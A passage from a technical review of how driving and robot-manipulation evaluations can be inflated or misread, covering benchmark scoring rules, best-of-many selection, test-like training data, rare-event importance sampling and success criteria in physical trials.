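A scoring rule can also give developers a reason to build a worse driver. CARLA's previous rules, in *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0*, multiplied the score by a fixed factor for every infraction, such as 0.6 for hitting another vehicle. Suppose a car hits one vehicle in every tenth of a route. If it stops after a fifth of the route, it scores 20 × 0.6² = 7.2. If it drives to the end, it scores 100 × 0.6¹⁰ = 0.6. The car therefore scores about twelve times as many points by stopping early.

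According to CARLA, entrants began looking for the best moment to stop instead of trying to complete the route. Zimmerlin and colleagues showed theoretically that the metric encouraged this, and proposed a change. In March 2025, CARLA introduced the current formula, under which the same car scores 8.3 for completing a fifth of the route and 12.5 for completing all of it. The routes stayed the same, but CARLA advises against comparing scores from before and after the change.

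The new formula removes the advantage of stopping early if a car makes mistakes at a steady rate, but not in every case. A car that has driven 90% of a route without an infraction scores 90 if it stops there, but 50 if it continues to the end and hits a pedestrian. A developer who knows that the car usually fails in a certain scenario could still gain points by having it stop just before it.

The routes used for the official ranking are secret, according to CARLA's *Get started with Leaderboard 2.1*. This did not prevent early stopping, because entrants only needed to know the scoring formula.

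### Choosing the best of ten versions

A developer can tune to the test suite without any such trick. Suppose a developer has ten versions of a driving system, and each would succeed on 80% of routes in the long run. The developer runs all ten on the same 50 public routes and reports the best result.

If each version passes or fails every route independently, its score has a standard deviation of √(0.8 × 0.2/50), or 5.7 percentage points. The highest of ten draws from a bell curve is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the expected best score is about 89%. The exact binomial calculation gives 88.3%. The developer would then report a failure rate of about 12% for a system that really fails 20% of the time. On 50 new routes, the chosen version would score 80% on average.

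If a developer tests ten versions and reports the best one, a confidence bound calculated as though there had been only one version does not account for that selection. With five failures in 50 routes, the one-sided 95% upper bound on the failure rate is just under 20%. A single version with a true failure rate of 20% has a 4.8% chance of failing five or fewer routes, but if all ten versions have that failure rate and their results are independent, the chance that at least one does this well is 39%.

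The effect grows with the number of versions and shrinks with the number of routes. The expected best score is about 93% with 100 versions on 50 routes, and about 83% with ten versions on 500 routes.

Real versions of one system tend to fail on the same routes, so their scores are closer together and the effect is smaller than in this example. Chance differences can still be large. In *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models*, Jaeger, Chitta and Geiger (2023) trained an earlier version of TF++ three times by the same method. Its mean driving score in two towns kept out of training was 70, with a standard deviation of 6. With that much variation, a team that trained three times and published only the best result would gain about 5 points on average.

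It is sensible to choose the version with the best score, but it is a mistake to report that score as the system's performance, because the selection biases it. A held-out test of the chosen version would give an unbiased figure.

### Near-copies of the test in training

A model can also score well because its training data resemble the test. When Jaeger and colleagues added the two towns to the training data, their model's driving score rose from 70 to 90. The rule-based program that produced the training examples scored 94. They added the towns only to measure how much of the remaining error came from unfamiliar places, and they warned that the score of 90 could not be fairly compared with other models' scores.

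Zimmerlin and colleagues point out that models have already seen Bench2Drive's towns in training, which is part of the benchmark's design. TF++ scored 84 on Bench2Drive but 5.6 on the Leaderboard's secret routes in Town14. Most of that gap probably has causes other than familiarity with the towns. The Leaderboard's public routes average 9 to 12 km and contain about 100 scenarios each, and at the time every infraction multiplied the score by a factor below 1. Even a car that passed 99% of scenarios would usually incur at least one penalty on such a route.

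A comparison on the same routes is more informative. In *PlanT 2.0*, Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2025) trained a planning model and tested it on CARLA's 20 public validation routes, which are all in Town13. On a version of the driving score that corrects for the early-stopping problem, the model scored 28.6 when its training data included Town13 and 13.4 when it didn't. The paper reports both scores, but a team that published only the first could easily give readers the impression that the model drives that well in a new town.

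Unfamiliar streets may explain only part of the loss. Almost 40% of the original data came from Town13, and the researchers replaced it with repeated examples from elsewhere, so the second model also learned from less varied data. They mention this as a possible cause.

They then changed individual objects to find out what the model was responding to. PlanT 2.0 receives object positions directly from the simulator, so it cannot fail by misreading a camera image. When the researchers moved a construction site into the opposite lane, the model still planned a path around it. When they removed the traffic cones but left the large warning sign in the road, the model did not react. Construction sites in CARLA are so alike that a model can succeed by treating cones as a signal to change lanes, wherever the cones are.

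The model had also memorised the manoeuvre. The program that generated its training examples always changed lanes in much the same way. When the researchers placed the car unusually close to an obstacle, the model did not steer more sharply, and its planned path ran into the obstacle. PlanT 2.0 still scored 74.7 on Longest6 v2, a suite of simpler routes about 1.5 km long, which was slightly more than the 73 scored by the program it had learned from.

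### Familiar and altered routes in Fail2Drive

The same three researchers, Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2026), turned these experiments into a test suite called *Fail2Drive*. It has 100 pairs of short routes in Town13, averaging 219 metres. One route in each pair uses only standard CARLA content. The other has the same location and traffic but includes one of 17 new kinds of scenario, such as an animal crossing in place of a pedestrian, or a parked car at an odd angle. Because the road is the same, a difference in score cannot come from a harder bend or an unfamiliar street.

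They tested seven models with three random seeds each. Six drive from camera images, and one of these, TF++, also uses lidar. The seventh, PlanT 2.0, again received object positions from the simulator. Orion and SimLingo are built around language models and can describe the scene or their planned actions.

| Model | Driving score on Bench2Drive | Success on familiar routes | Success on altered routes | Relative drop in success |
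|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | 59.9 | 39.1% | 31.4% | 19.7% |
| UniAD | 45.8 | 36.3% | 27.6% | 24.0% |
| Orion | 77.8 | 52.0% | 46.0% | 11.5% |
| HiP-AD | 86.8 | 70.7% | 56.7% | 19.8% |
| SimLingo | 85.1 | 79.3% | 55.0% | 30.6% |
| TF++ | 84.2 | 78.5% | 61.1% | 22.2% |
| PlanT 2.0 | 92.4 | 85.0% | 58.0% | 31.8% |

The average relative drop is 22.8%, or 15 percentage points. The change looks larger as a failure rate. PlanT 2.0 failed on 15% of the familiar routes and 42% of the altered ones, nearly three times as often.

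The researchers examined the four best models in more detail, using a score that combines the driving score and the success rate. This score fell by an average of 7% when the models only had to slow down or stop for something unfamiliar, and by 34% when they had to steer around an unfamiliar obstacle. The largest drop, 54%, came in scenarios that required behaviour the models had rarely or never seen in training, such as waiting in front of a completely blocked road.

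Many of these failures had the same cause as those in the cone experiment. PlanT 2.0's score fell from 100 to zero when construction sites had no cones. TF++'s score fell from 33 to zero when only the main warning sign was missing. When objects that CARLA does not normally use as obstacles stood in the lane, no model scored above 23. The researchers also put a wall across the road, in most cases with a photograph of a road printed on it. All four models' scores fell from about 100 to zero, including that of TF++, whose lidar does not depend on what the picture shows.

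SimLingo had particular trouble with a group of pedestrians walking along its lane, colliding with them in 87% of cases. Its text output often described a car or cyclist that wasn't there. Some apparent failures were milder. When stop signs had snow or stickers on them, its rate of stop-sign infractions rose from 6% to 33%, but it still recognised the signs and only stopped too far from the line.

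Pairing a familiar route with an altered one works best where one object replaces another, as with the animals and the rearranged construction sites. For the wall, the blocked road and the walking pedestrians, the familiar route is an empty road, so the altered route is both new and harder, and the drop combines the two effects. To check that the scenarios could be solved, the researchers ran a rule-based program with full access to the simulator. It succeeded on 95% of the altered routes, but they had extended its rules for that purpose, so its small drop of 2% is not evidence that rule-based driving generalises better.

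All three researchers work at the University of Tübingen, where other members of their group developed TF++. The averages depend on the choice of obstacles, and an independent team might have chosen different ones, though this does not make the results wrong.

Gerstenecker and colleagues limit their claims to controlled tests in the CARLA simulator. Its graphics are only partly realistic, and no test can cover every rare situation. They argue that robustness in CARLA is a necessary first step but not enough for real roads. Calling it necessary may go slightly too far, since the artificial scenery could cause a system trained on real images to fail in CARLA.

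### Plans on paper and cars in motion

CARLA's tests are closed-loop, meaning that the car's steering changes what it sees next. An open-loop test instead compares a plan with a recording, so the model's steering doesn't affect what it sees. Such tests need few resources and can use real camera images. For several years, many researchers relied on one from the nuScenes dataset, which measured the distance between the planned path and the human driver's path.

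Gao and colleagues cite two studies (Zhai and colleagues, 2023; Li and colleagues, 2024) which found that a model could score well on this measure by extrapolating the car's motion. This works because a car's current speed and direction predict most of where it will be a few seconds later. Zhai and colleagues' example, AD-MLP, used no camera images, and it did not succeed on any route in the Bench2Drive results that Zimmerlin and colleagues collected.

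Another recorded dataset, nuPlan, supports both open-loop and closed-loop tests, and Dauner and colleagues reported in 2023 that the two kinds of score ranked planners differently. NAVSIM then replaced the distance measure with checks for collisions and leaving the road, and its second version added a second plan from a nearby position. But the model still never has to drive in a situation created by its own earlier plan.

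Gao and colleagues tested what this omission hides. Their suite, LaWanle, has 269 ordinary turns at junctions from three closed-loop simulators (AlpaSim, Odyssey and HUGSIM) that reconstruct real streets from recordings. A model fails a turn if it leaves the road, causes a collision, misses the turn, stalls or never reaches the junction. This rule is lenient because it doesn't count running a red light as a failure.

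Four of the models had NAVSIM results, and their plans succeeded on 86% to 95% of those turns under a stricter rule. When the same four had to drive the turns, they passed 9% to 68%, depending on the model and the simulator. About half of the NAVSIM samples begin with the car already turning, so a model can often succeed by continuing the turn the human driver had started.

The cars seldom failed because of other traffic. On HUGSIM, the researchers started each turn from eight slightly different positions, and most models passed some turns from one start and failed them from another. The difference appeared inside the junction, where a small error in direction grew. In another experiment, the researchers rotated the car by 4° at the entrance to the junction in turns that three models had passed. The models then failed between a fifth and a third of these turns, but only when the rotation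 was towards one side, which differed between models. When the researchers corrected the direction of each plan in failed turns, usually by less than 2°, about half of those turns succeeded.

An overall closed-loop score can also hide the problem. Two models both scored 0.46 on HUGSIM, but one passed 68% of the turns (95% interval 51% to 83%) and the other 51% (34% to 67%). These intervals overlap, which weakens the example. HUGSIM's 99 turns lie at only 22 places, and the researchers could statistically distinguish the models in only 4 of the 21 pairs they compared.

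They also found what they call a home advantage. Five models, including their own, came from teams that had trained on one of the simulators or published results on it. These models passed an average of 64% of turns on that simulator and 36% on the other two. Even a team that kept the scenes out of training may have chosen its final version by its score on that simulator.

### Whether rankings survive a new test

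If tuning raised every system's score by the same amount, the scores would be too high but readers could still trust the ranking. Image recognition offers some evidence for this. Recht and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, collected new test images for two long-used suites, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on one suite and 11 to 14 on the other, but the order of the models changed little. They attributed the fall mainly to the new images being slightly harder, and found little sign that years of reuse had made the old tests less reliable.

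The closest equivalent in driving is a comparison of Bench2Drive with the familiar half of Fail2Drive, which also uses short routes and standard scenarios. Six of the seven models had lower driving scores on the Fail2Drive routes, and the average over all seven fell by 11 points. Of the 21 pairs of models, 17 kept their order. This resembles the image-recognition result, although the two driving suites also differ in their mix of scenarios.

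On the altered routes, 18 of the 21 pairs of models were in the same order as on Bench2Drive, but most of that agreement comes from models with very different success rates. Among the four best, only three of the six pairs kept their order, as we would expect from chance alone. Their success rates on the altered routes lie between 55% and 61%, and with 100 routes the standard error of each is about 5 points, so we cannot tell from this test which of them generalises best.

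A change in the type of test can upset the ranking completely, as the four models with NAVSIM scores show:

| Model | NAVSIM score | Turns passed on AlpaSim | Turns passed on Odyssey | Turns passed on HUGSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WA-JEPA | 91.7 | 9% | 33% | 68% |
| DrivoR | 90.1 | 13% | 38% | 54% |
| AutoVLA | 89.2 | 19% | 13% | 42% |
| garage | 88.6 | 54% | 41% | 51% |

The order on AlpaSim is the exact reverse of that on NAVSIM, so even a three-point lead on NAVSIM did not predict a better result on AlpaSim. The order on HUGSIM is almost the same as on NAVSIM. Familiarity with the benchmarks may explain part of this, since the developers of garage worked with AlpaSim and those of WA-JEPA and DrivoR reported results on HUGSIM. Four models are too few for a general conclusion, and the differences among the three lowest results on AlpaSim could be due to chance.

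Recht and colleagues' finding therefore seems to hold for driving when the new test closely resembles the old one and the models differ widely in performance. Developers usually want to answer a harder question, such as which of two leading models is better in a new city.

### Remedies and their costs

A sealed test prevents developers from training on the test routes or checking every small change against them. CARLA's first Leaderboard used ten secret routes in two secret towns and ran each route five times in each of two kinds of weather. According to Jaeger and colleagues, a submission could wait up to three weeks for a free server and then took more than four days to run. They could run a similar amount of simulation on their own computers in three to six hours.

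Keeping test routes secret also makes results hard to explain. Jaeger and colleagues cite a set of changes that raised a model's score by 19 points on the secret routes but lowered it by 2 on public ones, and outsiders could not find out why. In their experience, no public suite reliably predicted the secret score. A developer who chooses between versions of a model by their scores on public routes may therefore discard the version that would have scored highest on the secret ones.

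A score from a sealed test applies only to the exact program that a team submitted. Jaeger and colleagues resubmitted published code for four leading models, in two cases after retraining the model. InterFuser's score fell from 76 to 34, TCP's from 70 to 48, and TransFuser's from 61 to 55, which reversed their order. The fourth model ran out of memory during the test and received zeros for the remaining routes. The published code may have differed from what the teams originally submitted, so the lower scores don't show that the original ones were false. Anyone reporting a score therefore needs to identify the version tested and make it available.

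Organisers can also limit submissions. CARLA currently allows each team 20 a month, which prevents thousands of attempts but still lets a team pick its best score from several. If a team submitted 20 equally good versions, each with a true success rate of 80%, to a sealed suite of 50 independent routes, we would expect the best score to be about 90%. A limit of one or two a month would reduce this inflation, but teams would learn about real errors more slowly.

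Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, proposed limiting what the organiser reveals. A team sees a new score only if it beats the team's previous best by a set margin. Otherwise the organiser repeats the old score. This prevents the team from combining many tiny, accidental gains into a large one. The possible error in the published best score grows only with the logarithm of the number of submissions.

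However, the mechanism needs a large test. Its error bound shrinks roughly with the cube root of the number of cases, so halving the bound takes about eight times as many cases. On a suite of 50 routes, a margin of one standard deviation would be nearly 6 points. A real improvement of 3 points would usually fall short of that margin, while the best score among ten equally good versions could still exceed it by chance. Driving suites with a few dozen or a few hundred routes are probably too small to benefit much.

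Fresh scenarios avoid the problem until they become public and developers can tune to them too. They also take work to build and check. Fail2Drive includes tools for making more, and other researchers use search programs to find scenarios in which a system fails. Fail2Drive's rules forbid training on its routes, scenarios or new objects, but an outsider would find that hard to enforce. The rules also do not stop a team from testing twenty versions of its system on the suite and publishing the best.

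Disclosure takes much less effort. A team can state how many versions it ran on the suite, how it chose the final one, and whether the training data included the test towns. Gao and colleagues show why this matters. They retrained their own model with data meant to improve its turns, and two of the resulting versions passed 8 and 9 percentage points more turns on Odyssey than before. A control trained for just as long without the new data improved by 5 points, and the advantage of the new data was no longer statistically clear. Without the control, a reader would have credited the new data with the whole gain. Gao and colleagues also disclosed that they had chosen this kind of data after seeing an earlier attempt fail on the same suite.

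Finally, evaluators can list failures by scenario, as Gao and colleagues recommend for manoeuvres such as turns. A list would have shown the pedestrian collision behind the score of 97.5, and it lets readers judge which failures matter. But dividing a suite into scenarios leaves few runs in each. Bench2Drive has five routes for each of its 44 scenario types, and a car that passes all five could still have a failure rate of up to 45% for that type, by the one-sided 95% bound. Lowering that bound to 5% for every type would require 59 routes of each without a failure, or about 2,600 in total, nearly twelve times as many as the suite contains.

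## Generated and weighted rare scenarios

A fixed suite contains only situations that its designers have staged. A simulator can also generate traffic from a statistical model of how people drive, so that dangerous situations arise about as often as on real roads and crashes are very rare. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues reported 234 million simulated drives of 400 metres each on a two-lane highway. The tested car crashed 1.58 times per 10 million drives, or about 37 times in all.

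The precision of an estimated crash rate depends mainly on how many crashes the tester observes. A 90% confidence interval that extends 30% either side of the estimate requires about 30 crashes (1.645²/0.3²). Observing that many with Feng and colleagues' car takes 190 million drives. *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios* (2016) points out that the number of drives needed grows without limit as crashes become rarer.

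Testers can study rare failures in two ways. They can search for them, using a program that controls the other road users and tries different moves until the car crashes. Or they can make dangerous traffic more common than it really is, and correct for this by giving each crash less weight. A search can reveal faults, but only the weighted method estimates how often the car would crash. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018) argues for estimating a probability because nobody can fully define correct driving. For example, if a car runs a red light to escape an out-of-control truck, whether it acted correctly depends on whom it endangered.

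### Frequency times failure probability

To turn failure probabilities into a road rate, the tester multiplies each scenario's frequency by its failure probability and adds the results, using the sum introduced earlier, Σ *fᵢpᵢ*. Suppose a car has to slow down for merging traffic 10 times per 1,000 miles and crashes in 1 of 100,000 such encounters. It meets an oncoming car in its own lane 0.01 times per 1,000 miles and crashes in 1 of 100 of them.

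- Merging traffic: 10/1,000 × 1/100,000 = 0.1 crashes per million miles.
- Oncoming car: 0.01/1,000 × 1/100 = 0.1 crashes per million miles.

The failure probabilities differ a thousandfold, but each scenario adds the same amount to the road rate. A tester who ran each scenario 1,000 times would expect about ten crashes with oncoming cars and would almost certainly see none in merging traffic. A developer who worked only from those results would miss half of the risk.

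The frequencies are estimates too. An oncoming car appears in the lane once every 100,000 miles on average, so a million miles of recorded driving would contain about ten cases. If ten are observed, the 95% interval for the expected number is 4.8 to 18.4, so this scenario could contribute anywhere from 0.05 to 0.18 crashes per million miles. More simulation would not narrow that range, because the uncertainty comes from the road data.

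### Importance sampling, step by step

A list of scenario types groups all merges together, even though one driver may leave a gap of fifty metres and another only five. Importance sampling applies the same correction to individual runs.

Let *x* stand for everything random in a run, such as the gaps, the speeds and the moves of other drivers. *P*(*x*) is its probability in natural traffic, and *C*(*x*) is 1 if the car crashes and 0 if it doesn't. The crash probability is then

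*μ* = Σ *P*(*x*) *C*(*x*)

Plain simulation draws runs from *P* and counts the crashes. Suppose that the tester draws them instead from another distribution, *q*, in which dangerous situations are more common. Multiplying and dividing by *q*(*x*) leaves the sum unchanged:

*μ* = Σ *q*(*x*) × [*P*(*x*)/*q*(*x*)] × *C*(*x*)

This is an average over runs drawn from *q*, in which each crash counts with a weight of *w*(*x*) = *P*(*x*)/*q*(*x*). The tester therefore adds up the weights of the crashes and divides by the number of runs, *n*. The variance of this estimate is

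(1/*n*) × [Σ *q*(*x*) *w*(*x*)² *C*(*x*) − *μ*²]

Suppose one cut-in in 10,000 is very close, and the car crashes in 10% of the close ones and in none of the others. The true crash probability is 1 in 100,000, and plain simulation needs 3 million runs to produce 30 crashes. If the tester makes half of all cut-ins close, the car crashes in 5% of runs. The tester then weights each crash by 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002, so the estimated crash probability is 5% × 0.0002, which is again 1 in 100,000. The variance per run is about 5,000 times smaller, so about 570 runs give the same precision.

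The ideal *q* would generate only crashes, in their natural proportions. Every run would then have the same weight, *μ*, and the variance would be zero. But the tester would already have to know *μ* to construct that distribution.

The method underestimates the crash probability when *q* leaves out a way of crashing. Suppose the car also has a fault the tester doesn't know about. One cut-in in 10,000 comes from a lorry with a low trailer, at a normal distance, and the car hits the trailer in 10% of these cases. The true crash probability is now 2 in 100,000. If *q* never generates low trailers, the estimate settles at half the true value, and more runs narrow the confidence interval without correcting the error.

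If low trailers instead appear among the normal cut-ins at their natural frequency, the estimate is unbiased, meaning it would be right on average over many repetitions of the whole test. But 570 runs have only a 0.3% chance of including a trailer crash, so almost every tester would report half the true rate, with a misleadingly narrow interval. If a trailer crash did occur, its weight would be 2, and the estimate would jump to about 175 times the true rate.

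A good sampling distribution has to cover every important kind of failure. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* (2022) notes that this often requires a distribution with several peaks, whereas a program that only maximises a reward can settle on a single peak.

### From single lane changes to whole drives

In *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Using Piecewise Mixture Models*, Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2017) applied importance sampling to cars that cut in ahead of an automated vehicle. They took 403,581 lane changes from over 2 million miles of recorded driving and described each by the other car's speed, its distance and the time to collision. To find a good sampling distribution, they started with an easier target than a crash, such as a very small gap, and tightened it step by step. They also kept the probability of every part of the distribution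 above a minimum, because a probability of zero could bias the result.

They estimated 7.4 crashes per 10 million lane changes. This took 7,840 runs on average, where plain simulation would have needed 55 million, and they describe their method as 7,000 times faster. Finding the sampling distribution took another 24,000 runs. Including those, the method was still about 1,700 times faster.

The result is a crash rate per lane change. Counting all the recorded lane changes, about one every five miles, gives a road rate of 0.15 crashes per million miles for this scenario. An earlier model by some of the same researchers used only the 173,692 lane changes in which the gap was closing. Counting only those would give 0.06 crashes per million miles, so a reader needs to know which lane changes the estimate covers.

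Longer drives are harder because the weight of a run is the product of the weights of all its moves. If each altered move multiplies the average squared weight by 1.1, 100 altered moves multiply it by nearly 14,000. *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022) gives this exponential growth as the reason most such methods covered only short scenarios with few vehicles. Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, reduced the problem by altering only a few moves and leaving the rest of the traffic natural.

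Feng and colleagues (2023) trained a neural network to decide when another vehicle should make a dangerous move. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, but nearly all the training data contained no danger, and the network learned nothing from it. They removed the uneventful moments and joined up the rest, a method they call dense reinforcement learning. In their highway test, the car being tested crashed 3.21 times per 1,000 drives, about 20,000 times as often as in natural traffic. After weighting, the crash rates agreed with those from plain simulation to within the precision of the test.

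| Test | Plain runs needed | Weighted runs needed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lane changes (Huang and colleagues) | 55 million | 7,840 | ±20% at 80% confidence |
| 400-metre highway drives (Feng and colleagues) | 190 million | 91,000 | ±30% at 90% confidence |
| Simulated German roundabout (Feng and colleagues) | 8.9 million | 3,760 | ±30% at 90% confidence |
| Real car on a highway test track, with virtual traffic (Feng and colleagues) | 25 million | 156 | ±30% at 90% confidence |

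One variant of the training method, which learned from traffic it was itself generating, produced more and more crashes as training went on, but its weighted estimate of the crash rate was too low. A rising number of crashes therefore does not prove that a generator samples well. Very short tests can also miss a kind of crash entirely. One that occurs in 1% of weighted drives has a 21% chance of not appearing in 156 of them.

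### The Behavioral Safety Assessment papers

Researchers at the University of Michigan, including several who developed these methods, have since built them into a proposed third-party safety assessment. Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025) published the first version in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*. A revision followed in two parts. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe the method in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, and *Part II* reports the results. The researchers tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source ADS.

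One half of the assessment, the Driving Intelligence Test, estimates a crash rate. The car drives laps of a simulated copy of Mcity, the university's test track, among drivers who sometimes overlook another vehicle. At each moment, the program multiplies the probability of each move a nearby vehicle could make by the chance that the move would cause a crash, and uses the results to select the most dangerous vehicle. The 2025 version makes dangerous moves up to 3,000 times as likely as in natural traffic, but caps their probability at 10% at intersections and 1% elsewhere. A move made 3,000 times as likely gets a weight of 1/3,000.

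After about 3,500 laps, the researchers estimated 3.01 crashes per 1,000 miles, about 1,000 times the human rate in Michigan. The main text gives no confidence interval. At that rate, plain simulation would produce 30 crashes in about 10,000 miles, so it would be a practical way to check the weighting.

The crash rate leaves out failures to detect objects, because the researchers gave the software the true positions of all objects. According to the 2025 paper, they also excluded laps on which the car got stuck, even though they found that Autoware could stop permanently in a small roundabout when another car encroached slightly. Autoware's developers fixed this fault after the researchers reported it.

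The program estimates the danger of each move using a model of a human driver in place of the car under test. It can therefore test any car without information about how the car's software works, but it may undersample situations that are easy for people and hard for the software, like the trailer in the earlier example.

The simulated drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 in the Michigan crash data for 2016 to 2021. The researchers had used the same data to set how often the simulated drivers make mistakes, so the match mainly shows that the adjustment worked, although they regard it as confirmation that the traffic is realistic. Data from another state or later years would be a better test of realism.

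For their 2023 paper, Feng and colleagues had also tested a car running Autoware at Mcity, and they estimated that plain testing would take 21 million runs. By the 30-crash rule, that implies about 1.4 crashes per million runs. If a run was about a mile long, this rate is about 2,000 times lower than the later estimate. The simulated traffic differed, and the software probably did too, so the results don't contradict each other, but neither applies to Autoware in general.

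The other half, the Behavioral Competency Test, stages 14 scenarios. It leaves out trivial cases and those in which no driver could avoid a collision, and samples the riskiest remaining cases most densely. Each case runs three times, and a single collision fails the whole scenario. In *Part II*, Autoware hit a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk in 26 of 33 cases (79%). Because the cases are not weighted by how often they occur, this percentage does not estimate how often Autoware would hit such pedestrians on a real street.

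Autoware passed six of the 14 scenarios in both versions, but they were not the same six, which the totals alone don't show. In 2025 it failed on cut-ins and passed on unprotected left turns, and in 2026 those results were reversed. The number of cases also changed, from 46 to 36 for cut-ins and from 53 to 91 for left turns, so the choice of cases may explain some of the difference.

The 2026 method also attaches a confidence level to a pass. It assumes a car that avoids a collision in one case will very probably avoid one in similar cases, and in the cut-in example it sets the chance of a hidden failure in similar cases to zero. The roundabout fault is a reason to doubt this assumption, since it appeared only when the two cars were in a particular position relative to each other.

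### What a searched-for collision rate means

Feng and colleagues also trained a program purely to cause crashes. It controlled the eight nearest vehicles, each with 33 possible moves every tenth of a second, and received 20 points for a crash and nothing otherwise. In one result, three vehicles surrounded the car until it crashed.

A collision rate from such a search measures how often this program can make this car crash using the moves it is permitted. It does not measure how often other drivers would behave that way. Unless the tester removes them, the rate may include crashes that no driver could have avoided.

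The result depends on the search budget as well. If each attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a crash, 100 attempts will probably find none, while 10,000 will almost certainly find some. "No failures found" therefore means little without the number of attempts. A large number of crashes does not imply many faults, either. *Black-Box Safety Validation of Autonomous Systems* (Beard and Baheri, 2022) reports that recent search programs based on reinforcement learning tend to keep exploiting failures they have already found and to cover the others poorly.

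### Training and testing on the same generator

Developers want to train on the failures they find. Suppose a generator produces only oncoming cars in the wrong lane, as in the earlier example, and training on them cuts the probability of a collision in the generated scenarios by 90%, from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000. Even if the full improvement carries over to real oncoming cars, the combined road rate for oncoming cars and merging traffic falls only from 0.20 to 0.11 crashes per million miles, because merging traffic is as dangerous as before.

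The road rate could even rise. If the car has learned to brake so sharply for nearby vehicles that its crash probability in merging traffic doubles, the total becomes 0.21. This is a realistic concern because in *Part II*, Autoware passed the cut-in scenario but overreacted in 81% of cases, and Liu and colleagues warn that braking harder than other drivers expect can lead to rear-end collisions.

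The improvement may also not carry over to real oncoming cars at all, because generated drivers follow patterns that real drivers don't. In the cut-in cases of the competency test, for example, the other car always changes lanes at a constant speed along a sine curve. A system trained on those cases could learn to predict the curve, much as PlanT 2.0 learned to react to traffic cones, and still misjudge a driver who hesitates halfway.

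Drawing new scenarios from the same generator only partly solves this. Liu and colleagues say that the random traffic in their Driving Intelligence Test reduces the risk of gaming. The randomness stops developers from memorising particular laps, but every new lap has the same kind of simulated driver. Weighting doesn't remove the problem either, because it corrects how often situations occur, not how people behave in them.

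Testers can at least report results for ordinary and dangerous situations separately. *Weakly Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Highway Driving via Virtual Safety Cages* tests its driving models both in typical traffic and against an adversary. With both results, readers can see whether an improvement in dangerous situations made ordinary driving worse.

### Evidence that an improvement carries over

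To show that training has reduced road risk, a developer should keep the old version and compare it with the new one on evidence not used in the training. The easiest such evidence to get is from a different generator, preferably one built by another team with a different model of human drivers. If the new version is no better there, it has probably adapted to the original generator. Feng and colleagues found that traffic trained to test one car model also gave an accurate crash rate for another. That is useful to testers who want to use a generator on a new car, but it doesn't show developers whether an improved car also performs better with a new generator.

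Reconstructions of real crashes use what drivers did instead of invented behaviour. But testers still have to guess how the other driver would have reacted if the car had braked earlier, and crashes between human drivers don't include situations that only software handles badly. Avoiding more of the reconstructed crashes is evidence of improvement, but estimating a crash rate also requires knowing how often each situation occurs and how many new crashes the software might cause.

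Road data are the most direct evidence and the slowest to collect. A fleet would have to drive tens of millions of miles to confirm a fall from 0.20 to 0.11 crashes per million miles, even if the developer knew the old rate exactly. A developer will therefore usually have to decide whether to release the new version based on the other two kinds of evidence, then use road data to check that decision.

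### What testers should publish

A report on generated scenarios has to identify the generator and its version, the moves it permits, and whether the developer used the generator to train or select the system. The search budget should include the runs used to build the sampler, such as Huang and colleagues' 24,000 runs. The report should count distinct faults as well as crashes.

If the report gives a road rate, it should also give the exposure weights, the driving data they came from and the uncertainty in both. For importance sampling, it should state how much of the estimate comes from the crash with the largest weight. In the trailer example, one crash would supply more than 99% of the estimate, and a reader who knew that would not trust it.

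Testers should check the simulator's realism against data that nobody used to adjust it. They should report which parts of the system the test bypassed, such as perception, and how many runs they excluded and why. They should also list the failures that remain after the last round of fixes, with an estimate of how often the situation behind each one occurs. The list should include failures that cause no collision, such as a car stopping permanently in a roundabout.

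## Physical robot trials

Tests with a real robot arm and real objects do not require a model of how a cup slips or how light falls on a table. But each trial takes time, and someone usually has to put the objects back afterwards, so researchers run few trials. The success rate they report depends on many small decisions about how to run the trials.

Physical robot trials usually test a manipulation policy, a program that turns camera images, joint positions and sometimes a written instruction into movements of a robot arm or hand. Many current policies learn from demonstrations, in which a person steers the robot through the task.

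### Who decides what counts as a success

A tester chooses a task, such as folding a shirt, and puts the objects in their starting positions. The policy runs until it finishes, time runs out or the operator stops it. Someone then judges whether the robot succeeded, resets the scene and starts the next trial.

Whether a trial counts as a success depends on the criterion used. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2024) describes a robot that poured ice from a cup into a sink, hesitated above the table, and then put the cup down and tipped it over. Two of the three researchers who watched considered the trial a failure, and the third considered it a success. The trial succeeded if the robot only had to pour the ice into the sink, but failed if the cup also had to end up standing on the table.

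Abuelsamen (2026), in *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, surveyed 113 papers on multi-fingered robot hands and found that 98 state a success criterion, but no two state the same one. One paper requires the robot to hold an object 10 cm above the table for 20 seconds, and another requires half a second in simulation. A third scores the same trials under two sets of thresholds, and the choice can change the success rate by nearly 20 percentage points.

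The operator can also affect the measured success rate. Suppose that 14 of 20 trials succeed, 4 fail, and the operator stops the other 2 because a camera cable has come loose. The success rate is 70% if the stopped trials count as failures and 78% if they are excluded, so the tester needs a rule for such cases before the first trial. Kress-Gazit and colleagues point out that an operator who recorded the demonstrations knows how to arrange the scene so that the robot does well. The operator may do this unintentionally.

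### Starting positions and resets

Kress-Gazit and colleagues tested two shirt-folding policies from five starting arrangements of the shirt, with five trials of each. Policy A succeeded in 72% of trials and policy B in 80%. Both policies succeeded in every trial from three of the arrangements. From the other two, A succeeded in 3 of 10 trials and B in 5 of 10. Policy A's reported success rate would therefore have been 100% if the tests had used only the three easy arrangements, and 30% if they had used only the two hard ones.

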